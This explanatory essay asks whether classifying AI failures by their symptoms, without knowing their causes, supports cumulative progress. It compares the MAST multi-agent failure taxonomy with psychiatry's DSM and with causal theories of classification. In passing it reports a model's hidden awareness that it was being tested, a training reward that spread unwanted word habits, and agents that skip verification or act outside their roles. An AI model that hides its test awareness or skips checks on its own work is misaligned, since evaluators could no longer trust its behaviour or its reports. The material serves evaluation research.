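# Can classifying AI failures without knowing their causes produce cumulative progress in evaluation?

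## What failure catalogues, causal theories and cumulative progress are

A failure catalogue, or failure taxonomy, is an organised list of the ways a system goes wrong, with a definition and examples for each. AI evaluators compile these lists for chatbots, coding tools and agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps), often without knowing why the failures occur. Progress is cumulative when later work builds on earlier work and corrects it. Whether failure catalogues can support such progress depends on what a category of failure is and how people expect to use it.

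Early training versions of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this during an audit before the model's release. Their findings, reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the same event at four levels.

The symptom, which any reader of the conversation would notice, is that the user writes in English and the model replies in Russian. In other conversations, the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

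The trigger is whatever in the input causes the model to switch languages. One prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible trigger, so the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model still replied in Russian. Their other evidence suggested that the trigger was subtle, misleading hints that the user was not a native English speaker.

The internal mechanism is the computation between prompt and reply. A language model works on activations, long lists of numbers that encode its internal state. The researchers trained two further models to make these readable. One turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The passages referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Across five conversations, one per language, references to the language of the coming reply appeared well before the reply began, while references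 to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

The researchers suspected that the problem began in training, where some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for the user's "real" language. The researchers later found examples of this kind.

The evidence for these descriptions varies in strength. Anyone can check the symptom. The champagne swap shows that the reply did not depend on one particular word, but it does not show which cues mattered. Anthropic acknowledges in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the text passages can be false in their details, though invention alone would be unlikely to produce the right language five times. The malformed data fit the training hypothesis well, but retraining the model without them would test it more directly.

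### Failure modes and the categories that hold them

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, described by what an observer can see. The term comes from reliability engineering, the study of how equipment breaks down. IEEE's *Failure Mode* gives the example of a capacitor, which may fail open, fail short or drift from its rated value. An engineer can record which of these happened without knowing what went on inside the part.

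Engineers distinguish a failure's mode from its cause. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". It defines failure cause separately, as the physical processes, design defects or other basic reasons for the failure, and it defines a corrective action as a change that corrects the cause. Another military standard, *MIL-STD-790G*, distinguishes further between the stress that activates a failure (such as heat or vibration), the chain of events that follows, and the abnormality that results. These three are close to trigger, mechanism and symptom.

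The 1980 standard excluded software. Its foreword acknowledged that such analyses were most often criticized for doing little to improve designs, and attributed this to lateness and poor contact with designers. A list of failure modes could therefore go unused even where engineers understood the physics. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the method to AI and keep the old columns. For brittleness, they list reliance on surface cues as a typical cause, a large change in performance under paraphrase as the signal, and stricter checks on input format as one of the controls. But failure modes are hard to separate from causes, since the name of another mode they list, "memory poisoning", already includes a cause.

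Most catalogues of AI failures use symptom-based categories, which group failures that look alike. AgentBench, a test suite for agents, sorts failures under labels such as "Invalid Format" and "Invalid Action", and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that these labels record observable symptoms rather than the internal computation. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which draws partly on the earlier MAST catalogue by Cemri and colleagues, sorts agent failures by where they appear in the trace, the full record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task.

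Some catalogues also promise to explain why models fail. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) argue in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* that benchmarks show when models fail but not why, so they built a catalogue from 35 datasets and 83 models. Identifying the kind of mistake in an answer explains why the answer was wrong, but not why the model made that kind of mistake.

Grouping by likeness also carries a logical risk in any field, because every pair in a group can share a feature without any feature being common to the whole group. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such a group an imperfect community and raised the problem against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct qualities out of similarities. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with three bars, one green and black, one black and red, and one green and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour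 appears in all three. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated system that places failures in a mathematical space, groups those that lie close together, and uses a language model to describe what each group has in common. The system also compares borderline failures with similar cases that the tested model got right, which should sharpen the description, but failures that lie close together may still have no single feature in common.

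A cause-based category groups cases that have the same cause, whether or not they look alike. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more frequent in ChatGPT, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more. Months later, OpenAI staff noticed that an optional personality called Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". They compared outputs from training and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. The words then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting.

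The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be part of the same habit as "goblin", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A catalogue that grouped all creature words together would have included "frog" with "goblin", and one that gave each word its own entry would not have shown which words were connected.

### What counts as a cause

A causal theory is an account of which changes would make a failure more or less likely, and why. This definition is based on the interventionist view of causation, an influential version of which the philosopher James Woodward published in 2003. On this view, roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y.

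Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the view with a barometer. Changes in air pressure move the needle and also bring storms, so someone who watches the needle can predict the weather. Someone who pushes the needle by hand changes nothing outside. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than merely observed:

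P(storm | reading = x) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = x)) = P(storm).

The phrase "in the right way" is needed because a change can affect the outcome by another route. A doctor may give patients a useless drug and see them recover because being treated encouraged them. Woodward therefore puts four conditions on an intervention on X that tests for an effect on Y. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged. The champagne swap comes close to this standard, because the researchers changed one word and kept the rest of the prompt. Comparing users who happen to mention vodka with users who do not would fall well short of it, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

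On this view, the size of an effect also depends on circumstances. The effect of changing X from x to x′ is the difference between the value Y would take under do(x′) and the value it would take under do(x), with background conditions B held fixed. For an AI system, B includes the model version, the instructions and the available tools. A cause that researchers establish for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

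The goblin case shows how much the level of causal knowledge matters. In March 2026, OpenAI removed the trigger by retiring the Nerdy personality, which made creature words rarer in the model then in use. But GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the root cause, used them more again, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI treated the symptom by adding an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the words. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered the data.

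OpenAI's account contains no internal mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, a mechanism explains the behaviour of a whole by the organisation and activities of its components. Interpretability research examines an AI model's internal computation to find the mechanisms behind its behaviour. Knowledge of mechanisms is only one kind of causal knowledge, and Woodward (2011) argues in *Mechanisms revisited* that even an account of a mechanism depends on facts about what makes a difference to what. A trigger or a training reward is also a cause, so someone can hold that evaluation needs causal knowledge without holding that it needs interpretability.

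### Agreement and validity

Before a category can be of use to anyone else, different people have to apply it in the same way. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters give the same label, but raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label traces "failure" or "no failure", and each rater uses each label half the time. By chance, they would agree on half the traces. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means they achieved 80 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

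The correction for chance matters most for rare failures. If two raters each flag 5 of 100 traces and never flag the same one, they still agree on the 90 traces that neither flagged. Raw agreement is therefore 90%, the same as before, even though the category is useless. Chance agreement is now 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives a kappa of about −0.05.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people take a category or score to mean, and high agreement does not establish it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated grader to search the text versions of a model's activations for signs that the model had detected a test without mentioning it. Two of them checked the grader by hand on 186 passages and agreed with it on 97 per cent. (Kappa would be 0.94 if half the passages had the label and 0.68 if one in twenty did.) This showed that the grader applied the label much as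 they did, but it could not show that the label tracked anything inside the model.

To validate test awareness as a category, researchers needed a validator, which is evidence from outside the category's definition. They compared test conversations with ordinary use and rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, and the measure of test awareness changed as they had predicted. Anthropic reports signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. This evidence is indirect because nobody can observe the awareness itself, but the results could have contradicted the prediction.

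### Projecting a category onto new cases

Evaluators mostly want to know about cases they have not yet seen. A pattern is projectible if people can justifiably extend it from the cases they have examined to those they have not. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes the puzzle Goodman used to show that fitting the evidence is not enough to make a pattern projectible. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so both descriptions fit the data perfectly, but they imply different colours for the first emerald that someone digs up after t.

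The date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word more artificial than "green", because people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched, meaning that we have used it in so many earlier predictions. W. V. Quine answered that the preference is no accident, since evolution shaped humans to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors.

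Quine's answer is less reassuring for neural networks. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations, often invisible to people, that make a network misclassify them. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, networks trained only on such images classified ordinary new images well, using patterns that people cannot see. Buckner leaves open whether these patterns are real features of the world or artefacts of the method. Either way, failures that look alike to a human cataloguer may have little in common in how the model processes them, and vice versa.

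The language switching raises a similar problem. "Replies in Russian to prompts that mention vodka" and "replies in Russian to prompts that hint at a Russian speaker" both fit the original conversation. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions about new prompts, and it took an experiment to choose between them.

### Four tests of progress

A catalogue makes progress if it improves over time on at least one of four tests. The first is agreement between raters, or how often different people or automated graders put the same trace in the same category, beyond what chance would produce. The second is prediction of new cases, or whether knowing the category helps to forecast failures on tasks or models that were not used to define it. The third is help with repair, or whether developers who know the category fix the problem more often, or with fewer side effects, than developers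 who do not. The fourth is consolidation, or whether many categories are replaced by fewer that explain more, as happened with raccoons, trolls and pigeons once OpenAI had found the reward.

Passing one test does not guarantee passing the others. For example, observers can agree on a barometer's reading and use it to forecast storms, but the reading won't help them prevent a storm.

Adding entries to a failure catalogue is not enough to pass any of the tests. Each new entry creates another boundary for raters to disagree about. It records a past failure without settling which future failures belong with it, and it names a problem without identifying what to change. It also increases the number of categories, which consolidation would reduce. A longer catalogue may still be better, but showing that takes evidence other than its length.

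There are three main positions on what would produce cumulative progress in evaluation. The first is that description is enough, because clear, shared categories can improve prediction and repair even when nobody knows what causes the failures. The second is that progress requires knowing the causes, because categories based on appearance will keep multiplying and will stop working when the models change. The third is that description and causal explanation must correct each other, through what philosophers call epistemic iteration. In this process, researchers use rough categories to look for causes, then use the causes they find to revise the categories, and each stage improves on the imperfect one before it.

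## The case for describing failures first

Those who favor describing failures first argue that when nobody knows the causes, a shared description of what goes wrong is the best place to start, and that a classification built on guesses would be worse. They can hold this view and still think causes are important.

Psychiatrists had this argument around 1980, when the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual. *DSM-III and the Revolution in the Classification of Mental Illness* (Mayes and Horwitz, 2005) describes a rapid change from broad conditions defined by their supposed causes to categories defined by symptoms.

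### Klerman's strategy

The psychiatrist Gerald Klerman defended the new manual in a debate that *Nosologomania* (Ghaemi, 2009) quotes at length. Klerman agreed that medicine should ideally classify by cause. But psychiatrists had little evidence about the causes of most disorders they treated, and he called description "a strategic mode of dealing with the frustrating reality". The manual listed explicit criteria for each diagnosis, and practitioners had tested in the field how consistently they could apply them. Klerman expected later editions to change with the evidence rather than with the claims of "competing ideological camps".

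Describing failures first matters most when researchers disagree about causes. If psychoanalysts and biological psychiatrists each define depression by their own theory, they will study different patients, and neither side can use the other's results. A shared list of symptoms lets them study the same patients and argue about what explains the symptoms.

Ghaemi also describes a 1970 study in which psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia in 65 per cent of their patients, and those in London in 34 per cent. When researchers applied one standard set of criteria to both groups, the figures were 32 and 26 per cent, so most of the difference had come from how the doctors made their diagnoses.

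Klerman thought a diagnosis alone was not enough to decide how to treat a patient. He said that researchers study disorders while clinicians treat individuals, and that no diagnostic system covers everything that matters about a patient. Similarly, someone comparing twenty AI models needs categories that fit all of them, while a developer repairing one agent also needs details that those categories leave out.

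Robert Michels, a psychoanalyst, argued on the other side that a classification can cover what psychiatrists can describe precisely or what they believe to be relevant, and that DSM-III had chosen precision. Michels said that if psychiatrists had applied that standard in 1850, they would never have developed the concept of schizophrenia, because its first formulation was too unreliable. Requiring agreement early can remove a vague category that later work would have made precise. Klerman's strategy can cope with such losses only if later editions are revised in response to evidence.

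### Lithium, anaesthesia and tested prediction

Klerman treated description as a temporary measure. A bolder argument is that AI evaluation may never need to explain mechanisms. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how either works, and employers judge people for high-stakes jobs by their behaviour, without scanning their brains. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* concludes that critics hold AI to a double standard. It proposes comparing all methods of interpreting a model by how well they predict what the model will do. The comparison would use four settings of increasing difficulty, the hardest of which would test whether a method's predictions carry over to other models.

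The paper includes a pilot that compared two methods on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and the other used features of the model's behaviour. On data unlike the data used to fit the methods, the probe did no better than chance. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts, was 0.501, compared with 0.104 for the behavioural features (lower is better). One probe on one small model is weak evidence about interpretability in general, but it shows that measurements of a model's internals can be less reliable than measurements of its behaviour.

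The lithium example supports less than it seems to, however, because doctors had causal knowledge about lithium even though they didn't know its mechanism. According to Ghaemi, clinical trials supported lithium and the other new psychiatric drugs of the period. In a controlled trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare the results. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it can show that lithium makes a difference without showing how. Even the position paper's own evidence comes from an intervention. When researchers limited how much text models could produce while reasoning, the models got worse at combining steps but could still match patterns, and this held in four model families.

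The medical examples count against requiring interpretability, but they do not show that evaluators can do without knowing causes. They also show why description is useful early on, since nobody can test lithium on mania without first having a way to recognise mania.

A related objection comes from *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), which argues that understanding cannot be inferred from predictive success alone, and that systems under pressure only to predict accurately will tend to become too complex for anyone to explain to others. A defender of description could accept this and reply that a failure catalogue, unlike a black-box predictor, is at least written in words that people can check and dispute.

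### How researchers built MAST

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a detailed attempt to carry out this programme for AI. A multi-agent system gives several language-model agents different roles in the same task. Such systems often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks, and Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to identify what goes wrong.

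The team, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, chose five open-source systems that differed in purpose and organisation. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. In another system, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as email. The researchers picked tasks the systems were meant to handle and collected more than 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each.

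They then used grounded theory, a qualitative method that develops categories from the data instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. In open coding, the first step, annotators marked passages where something went wrong, gave each problem a short label and kept notes. They compared each new label with the existing ones and continued until reading more traces produced no new ideas. Finally, they merged related labels into failure modes and sorted the modes into broader groups.

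Whether 150 traces are enough depends on how fine the categories are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on a different catalogue with 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81 per cent of the 26 detailed labels. Samples of 200 contained 92 per cent of the labels, and samples of 2,000 contained 99 per cent. If MAST is similar, its 150 traces were probably enough to find the main groups but missed some rare modes. The MAST paper does not claim to cover every kind of failure.

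Three annotators first labelled five traces separately and agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.24. They then discussed every disagreement and rewrote, split, merged, added or deleted failure modes until they agreed on all five traces. Kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The reported figure of 0.88 is the average of those two later rounds.

The catalogue changed a good deal. An earlier workshop paper by the team, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four groups. The first full version, from March 2025, had a final list of 14 modes in three groups, though one of its diagrams still showed a draft with 15. The latest version keeps those 14. The last column below totals that version's counts for 400 traces of ChatDev and a similar system, MetaGPT, running on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b.

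| Group | Failure mode | What an observer sees | Count in 400 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 217 |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 62 |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo work they have finished | 327 |
| | Loss of conversation history | Agents lose recent exchanges and return to an earlier state | 70 |
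| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on when they should stop | 270 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason | 61 |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear information without asking | 36 |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 142 |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something others need | 2 |
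| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's advice | 96 |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 147 |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Agents stop before the work is complete | 99 |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all checks | 189 |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check the result badly | 169 |

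The frequencies of the three groups vary widely between versions and samples. In the first version, which covered 151 traces, the groups accounted for 37, 31 and 31 per cent of failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes later MAST figures of 42, 37 and 21 per cent. The counts in the table work out at 50, 26 and 24 per cent. The latest version's dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, but the percentages still depend on which systems and models the researchers included, so they do not show how often AI agents in general fail in these ways.

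There were too many traces to label by hand, so the team used a language model, OpenAI's o1. With worked examples in its instructions, o1 reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human experts. It found 77 per cent of the failures they had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was not on their list. Kappa was 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems that were not used to build the catalogue. This is good evidence that the categories can be applied beyond the original five systems, and many informal lists of failures lack such evidence.

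### Using the catalogue for repair

The researchers also tried to fix two of the systems. In ChatDev, they had seen the chief product officer agent end discussions with the chief executive agent before dealing with all the requirements. They rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the agent that checks the work to look for task-specific edge cases. In a separate change, they let the work go back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review.

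On 32 programming tasks, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0 per cent to 34.4 per cent with the new prompts and 40.6 per cent with the new structure. The larger gain is 15.6 percentage points, although the introduction to the paper's first version gives it as 14 per cent. With the new structure, ChatDev produced 13 working programs instead of eight, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, the new structure raised the score from 89.6 to 91.5 per cent.

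The other system, AG2, attempted 200 mathematics problems in each of six runs. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a verification step raised its average score from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent. Splitting the work among three specialised agents gave no significant gain with GPT-4 but helped with GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues concluded that such fixes help in some settings but that more thorough redesigns are necessary.

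These studies show that people who have read the traces closely can sometimes improve a system. Whether the catalogue contributed to the improvements is unclear, because no second team tried to repair the systems from the same traces without it. The catalogue did help the researchers measure the effect of the repairs. When they used it to label new traces, they found that failures had fallen across the modes, more after the structural changes than after the new prompts.

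A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the categories. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent different kinds of feedback while it worked. The agent solved 60 per cent of a set of software problems with free-text reflection, 68 per cent with MAST's categories, and 70 per cent with AdaMAST, which generates categories from a system's own traces.

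### What MAST added on ITBench

By December 2025, IBM and the Berkeley team had applied MAST to ITBench, a set of realistic IT tasks such as finding out why a cloud service failed. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) report on 310 traces from an agent run on three models. Average recall, the share of correct answers that appeared among the agent's outputs, was 75.5 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6 per cent with Kimi-K2 and 12.4 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B.

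Those scores rank the models but give a developer little idea of what to fix. MAST added a profile of each model's failures. Failed Gemini runs showed an average of 2.6 failure modes, and incorrect verification was 52 per cent more common in them than in successful runs. Typically, the agent found the right signals and then stopped without checking them. Kimi's failed runs averaged 4.7 modes and often involved confusion about when to stop. GPT-OSS's failed runs averaged 5.3, and the model lost track of the conversation in 24 per cent of traces, compared with 7 per cent for Kimi and none for Gemini.

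These profiles suggest different repairs. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring Gemini to produce outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before it finishes, and having ordinary code decide when Kimi stops. They did not test either change on ITBench. Their claim that one early error sets off a chain of others in GPT-OSS remains a hypothesis, since nobody removed the early error to see whether the later ones disappeared.

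The comparison with successful runs was especially useful because it showed that some "failures" were harmless. Step repetition appeared in over 90 per cent of Kimi's successful runs. An agent waiting for a service to recover may well check the same measurement several times, as an engineer might. The categories were less clear for incorrect verification. The article calls it the strongest predictor of failure, yet also lists it among the flaws from which agents recover. Both can be true if the flaw is common in successful runs and somewhat more common in failed ones, but then finding it in a single trace does not show whether it did any damage.

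### What high agreement shows

The rise in agreement from 0.24 to 0.88 is a real improvement, and because the traces were new, the annotators could not simply repeat answers they had already settled. But the 0.88 covers ten traces and three people who had just spent hours rewriting the definitions together, and they may have shared an understanding that the written definitions don't contain.

The o1 results give some support to this suspicion. o1 reached a kappa of 0.58 with the definitions alone and 0.77 with worked examples added. Part of the remaining disagreement may reflect o1's limits, but the examples clearly contained information that the definitions lacked.

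Outside researchers have also had trouble applying MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents settled on a midpoint between their views, and finds no MAST mode that fits it cleanly. It suggests that the closest is mode 2.4, which it explains as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but mode 2.4 in MAST is information withholding. A proper test of the written definitions would have people who had never met the original annotators apply them to new traces.

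Joint revision can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. If annotators keep confusing two failure modes, merging them will improve kappa whether or not the distinction was real. Michels raised the same worry about schizophrenia. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge in their work on AdaMAST that their agreement check does not show that a category is correct.

### Causes inside the labels

MAST's individual modes mostly describe what an observer can see, but its group names also imply causes. A diagram in the first version called the first group "Poor Specification (System Design)". The latest version calls it "System Design Issues" and defines it as failures that *arise from* faults such as bad architecture or unclear instructions. Reading and sorting traces cannot establish that those faults caused the failures.

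One of the team's examples fits the old label poorly, because the specification was clear and the agents did not follow it. A user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepted standard notation such as "Ke8", and the system produced one that asked for coordinates instead.

The latest version also contains comparisons that come close to experiments on whether the failures in the first group depend mainly on design, as they should if bad design causes them. With MetaGPT's design unchanged, the number of traces that broke the task specification rose from 12 with Qwen to 94 with CodeLlama. In AG2, with the design and model fixed, the average number of "system design" failures per trace rose from 0.53 on school-level mathematics to 1.19 on olympiad problems. Design does matter for some modes. With Qwen, agents failed to recognise when to stop 94 times in ChatDev and only three times in MetaGPT.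 But the group as a whole mixes failures that vary with the design, the model and the difficulty of the task.

Readers have still taken the group names at face value. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes MAST as a catalogue of "design-time failures" such as ambiguous prompts. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explains "System Design Issues" as architectural flaws such as poor task routing and competition for resources, though neither is among MAST's 14 modes. It then uses MAST to justify an architectural solution. A developer who reasoned this way about failures with CodeLlama might spend weeks reorganising agents when a better model would have removed many of the failures.

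Klerman would give the group a neutral name and leave the cause open. AdaMAST instead sorts failures by whether the remedy lies in changing the software around the agents, changing a particular agent's role, or supplying missing knowledge about the task. This makes the causal claim explicit, so a developer can test it by making the change. But it leaves researchers with much less shared vocabulary for pooling their results, a drawback Klerman would have recognised. When AdaMAST generated catalogues for six domains, any two shared on average only 14 per cent of their combined categories.

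## The case that progress requires causes

A shared vocabulary is of limited use if nobody can tell which of its terms name the same problem. Follette and Houts (1996) made this complaint about American psychiatry's diagnostic manual in *Models of Scientific Progress and the Role of Theory in Taxonomy Development*, 16 years after DSM-III appeared. The manual had grown enormously since 1952, in both pages and diagnoses, and they took this growth as a sign of failure, because categories multiply when no theory connects them.

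The standard of progress in this argument comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that a science advances when a theory explains many observations with fewer, more general laws. Before Darwin, naturalists sorted living things by surface features and kept adding categories. The theory of evolution gave biologists a reason to group organisms by descent instead.

A growing list of disorders proves little by itself, however, because minds may go wrong in many unrelated ways, and a long list would then be accurate. Wakefield (1999), in *Philosophy of science and the progressiveness of the DSM's theory-neutral nosology*, defended the DSM's theory neutrality as scientifically progressive.

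Follette and Houts made a better argument from how the manual's editors reached decisions. For the fourth edition, in 1994, specialist groups reviewed the research and tended to propose new categories, while a central task force tried to keep the number down. The task force settled disputes by expert consensus, and its chair later acknowledged that some decisions rested on no data. A scale for rating how well a family or couple functions was proposed because family therapists had found the manual of little use. Without a theory of what causes the disorders, the editors had no agreed way to decide which categories to merge.

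MAST's annotators faced the same difficulty on a small scale. They merged failure modes until they agreed on the labels, without knowing which modes had the same cause. OpenAI, by contrast, could tell which creature words belonged together once it had found the faulty reward.

Symptom lists can also group very different cases together. Follette and Houts quote the manual's editors as saying that two patients can qualify for the same obsessive-compulsive diagnosis without sharing a single criterion. Such patients have less in common than Goodman's three bars, any two of which share a colour.

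### Treatment and the causes of outcomes

A second argument is about medical treatment. In *Mental health progress requires causal diagnostic nosology and scalable causal discovery*, Saxe, Bickman and colleagues (2022) argue that outcomes improve only when someone intervenes on their causes. They conclude that a medical field cannot advance unless it can tell causes from correlates and its classification (or "nosology") records the difference.

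Their example is appendicitis. Doctors use pain and tenderness in the lower right abdomen to infer that the appendix is inflamed. If they treated those symptoms as the problem itself, painkillers would appear to work while the patient got worse. OpenAI's instruction to its coding tool to avoid creature words also treated a symptom rather than its cause, though it was harmless.

On the interventionist view of causation, the first half of the thesis is true almost by definition. The second half, that the classification itself must record the causes, needs evidence. As evidence, Saxe and colleagues compare major depression with heart attack since 1980.

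In 1980, psychiatrists could not agree on what caused depression, so DSM-III defined it by its symptoms, a choice Klerman later defended. Later editions made only modest changes to the definition. A patient now needs at least five of nine symptoms, which allows 256 combinations, and nothing in the manual indicates whether different combinations call for different treatments. Cardiologists, by contrast, defined a heart attack as damage to heart muscle from a lack of blood. From 2000 they adopted blood tests for troponins, proteins that reveal such damage more accurately than earlier markers. They now classify heart attacks by cause, in six categories. Survival after a heart attack has improved greatly, while treatments for depression still fail many patients.

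This comparison does not isolate the effect of classification, because the two fields differed in what they knew as well as in what their classifications recorded. By 1980, after decades of work with electrocardiograms, cardiologists agreed on the cause of heart attacks, whereas psychiatrists had several rival theories of depression. That difference in knowledge could by itself explain the difference in progress.

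Saxe and colleagues' own account of heart attacks also weakens their argument. Doctors reduce the risk of heart attacks by treating blocked arteries, high cholesterol and smoking, none of which is in the diagnostic criteria. They get some of the field's most useful causal knowledge from research and treatment guidelines rather than from the definition of the disease.

Psychiatry also tends to lose disorders once their causes are found. In 1913, about a third of patients in mental hospitals had a condition called general paralysis of the insane. After researchers found that syphilis caused it, the condition passed to neurology and infectious disease. Temporal lobe epilepsy left psychiatry in the same way. Saxe and colleagues present these transfers as part of the problem, but they also bias any comparison between psychiatry and the rest of medicine, because psychiatry's successes get counted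 as successes of other specialties. A fairer test would give two groups of doctors the same causal knowledge and the same treatments, and have only one group classify disorders by cause.

The fifth edition of the manual, published in 2013, contains 157 disorders by a conservative count. Saxe and colleagues supply the rule for merging categories that Follette and Houts found missing. They would merge categories that have similar outcomes and respond to similar treatments, and separate those that differ in both. Evaluators could apply this rule to AI failures by checking whether the same repair removes two failure modes. This check is a causal experiment, but it does not require a theory of what happens inside the model.

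They go further and argue that the boundaries must follow the underlying pathology. Their example divides depression into three subtypes, each with its own brain state. The brain states have no names because the example is hypothetical, which shows how far off such a classification was in 2022.

### One label with two causes

Both papers argue that a symptom-based category can hide cases with different causes. Follette and Houts discuss a multimillion-dollar US trial that compared treatments for depression and found little difference between them. They suggest that depression may arise through several causal pathways. If some patients have a biological problem and others lack social skills, each treatment will help a different part of the group, and the average results may be similar.

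This could happen with AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose evaluators label 100 errors in each of three models as "hallucination", meaning that the model stated something false as fact. Some errors occur because the model lacked a document it needed, and others come from a habit of guessing learned in training. A retrieval fix, which fetches the missing documents, removes 90 per cent of the first kind and none of the second, while a training fix does the reverse.

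| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from missing documents | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Errors from guessing | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Errors the retrieval fix removes | 54 | 18 | 45 |
| Errors the training fix removes | 36 | 72 | 45 |

A developer who tried the retrieval fix on model A would report that it removes 54 per cent of hallucinations. On model B, it would remove only 18 per cent. The fix works equally well in both models on errors that come from missing documents, but these errors make up a smaller share of model B's hallucinations. If *p* is that share in a given model, the fix removes 0.9*p* of the model's hallucinations, and the label "hallucination" contains no information about *p*.

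Model C reproduces the puzzle of the depression trial. The two fixes tie at 45 errors each, so a comparison of averages would suggest that it doesn't matter which one a developer chooses. In fact, for any single error, one fix will probably work and the other is useless. Using both would remove 90. (The real trial has other possible explanations. The treatments may have helped through something they had in common, such as regular attention from a professional.)

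The argument shows that evaluators need to separate the two kinds of error, but not that they need to know the mechanism behind either. They could often tell them apart by checking the trace to see whether the model had the right document, which describes the failure without explaining it. But a trace contains thousands of details, and to pick out this one as important, an evaluator needs at least a suspicion about what causes the errors.

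### Classifying AI failures by mechanism

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), by the medically trained researcher Jihoon Jeong, is the most literal attempt to apply this programme to AI. It compares interpretability research to anatomy. Researchers can increasingly see the parts of a model, but they have no systematic way to diagnose a condition, tell it apart from similar ones and choose a treatment. The paper proposes a discipline with 15 branches, one of which classifies conditions and relates them to underlying mechanisms.

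Much of this does not exist yet. Jeong reports a working tool for scanning models' internals, but three of the five layers of the diagnostic framework remain conceptual, and Jeong calls the framework for treatment "entirely theoretical". This gap is serious because better treatment is the main reason to classify by cause.

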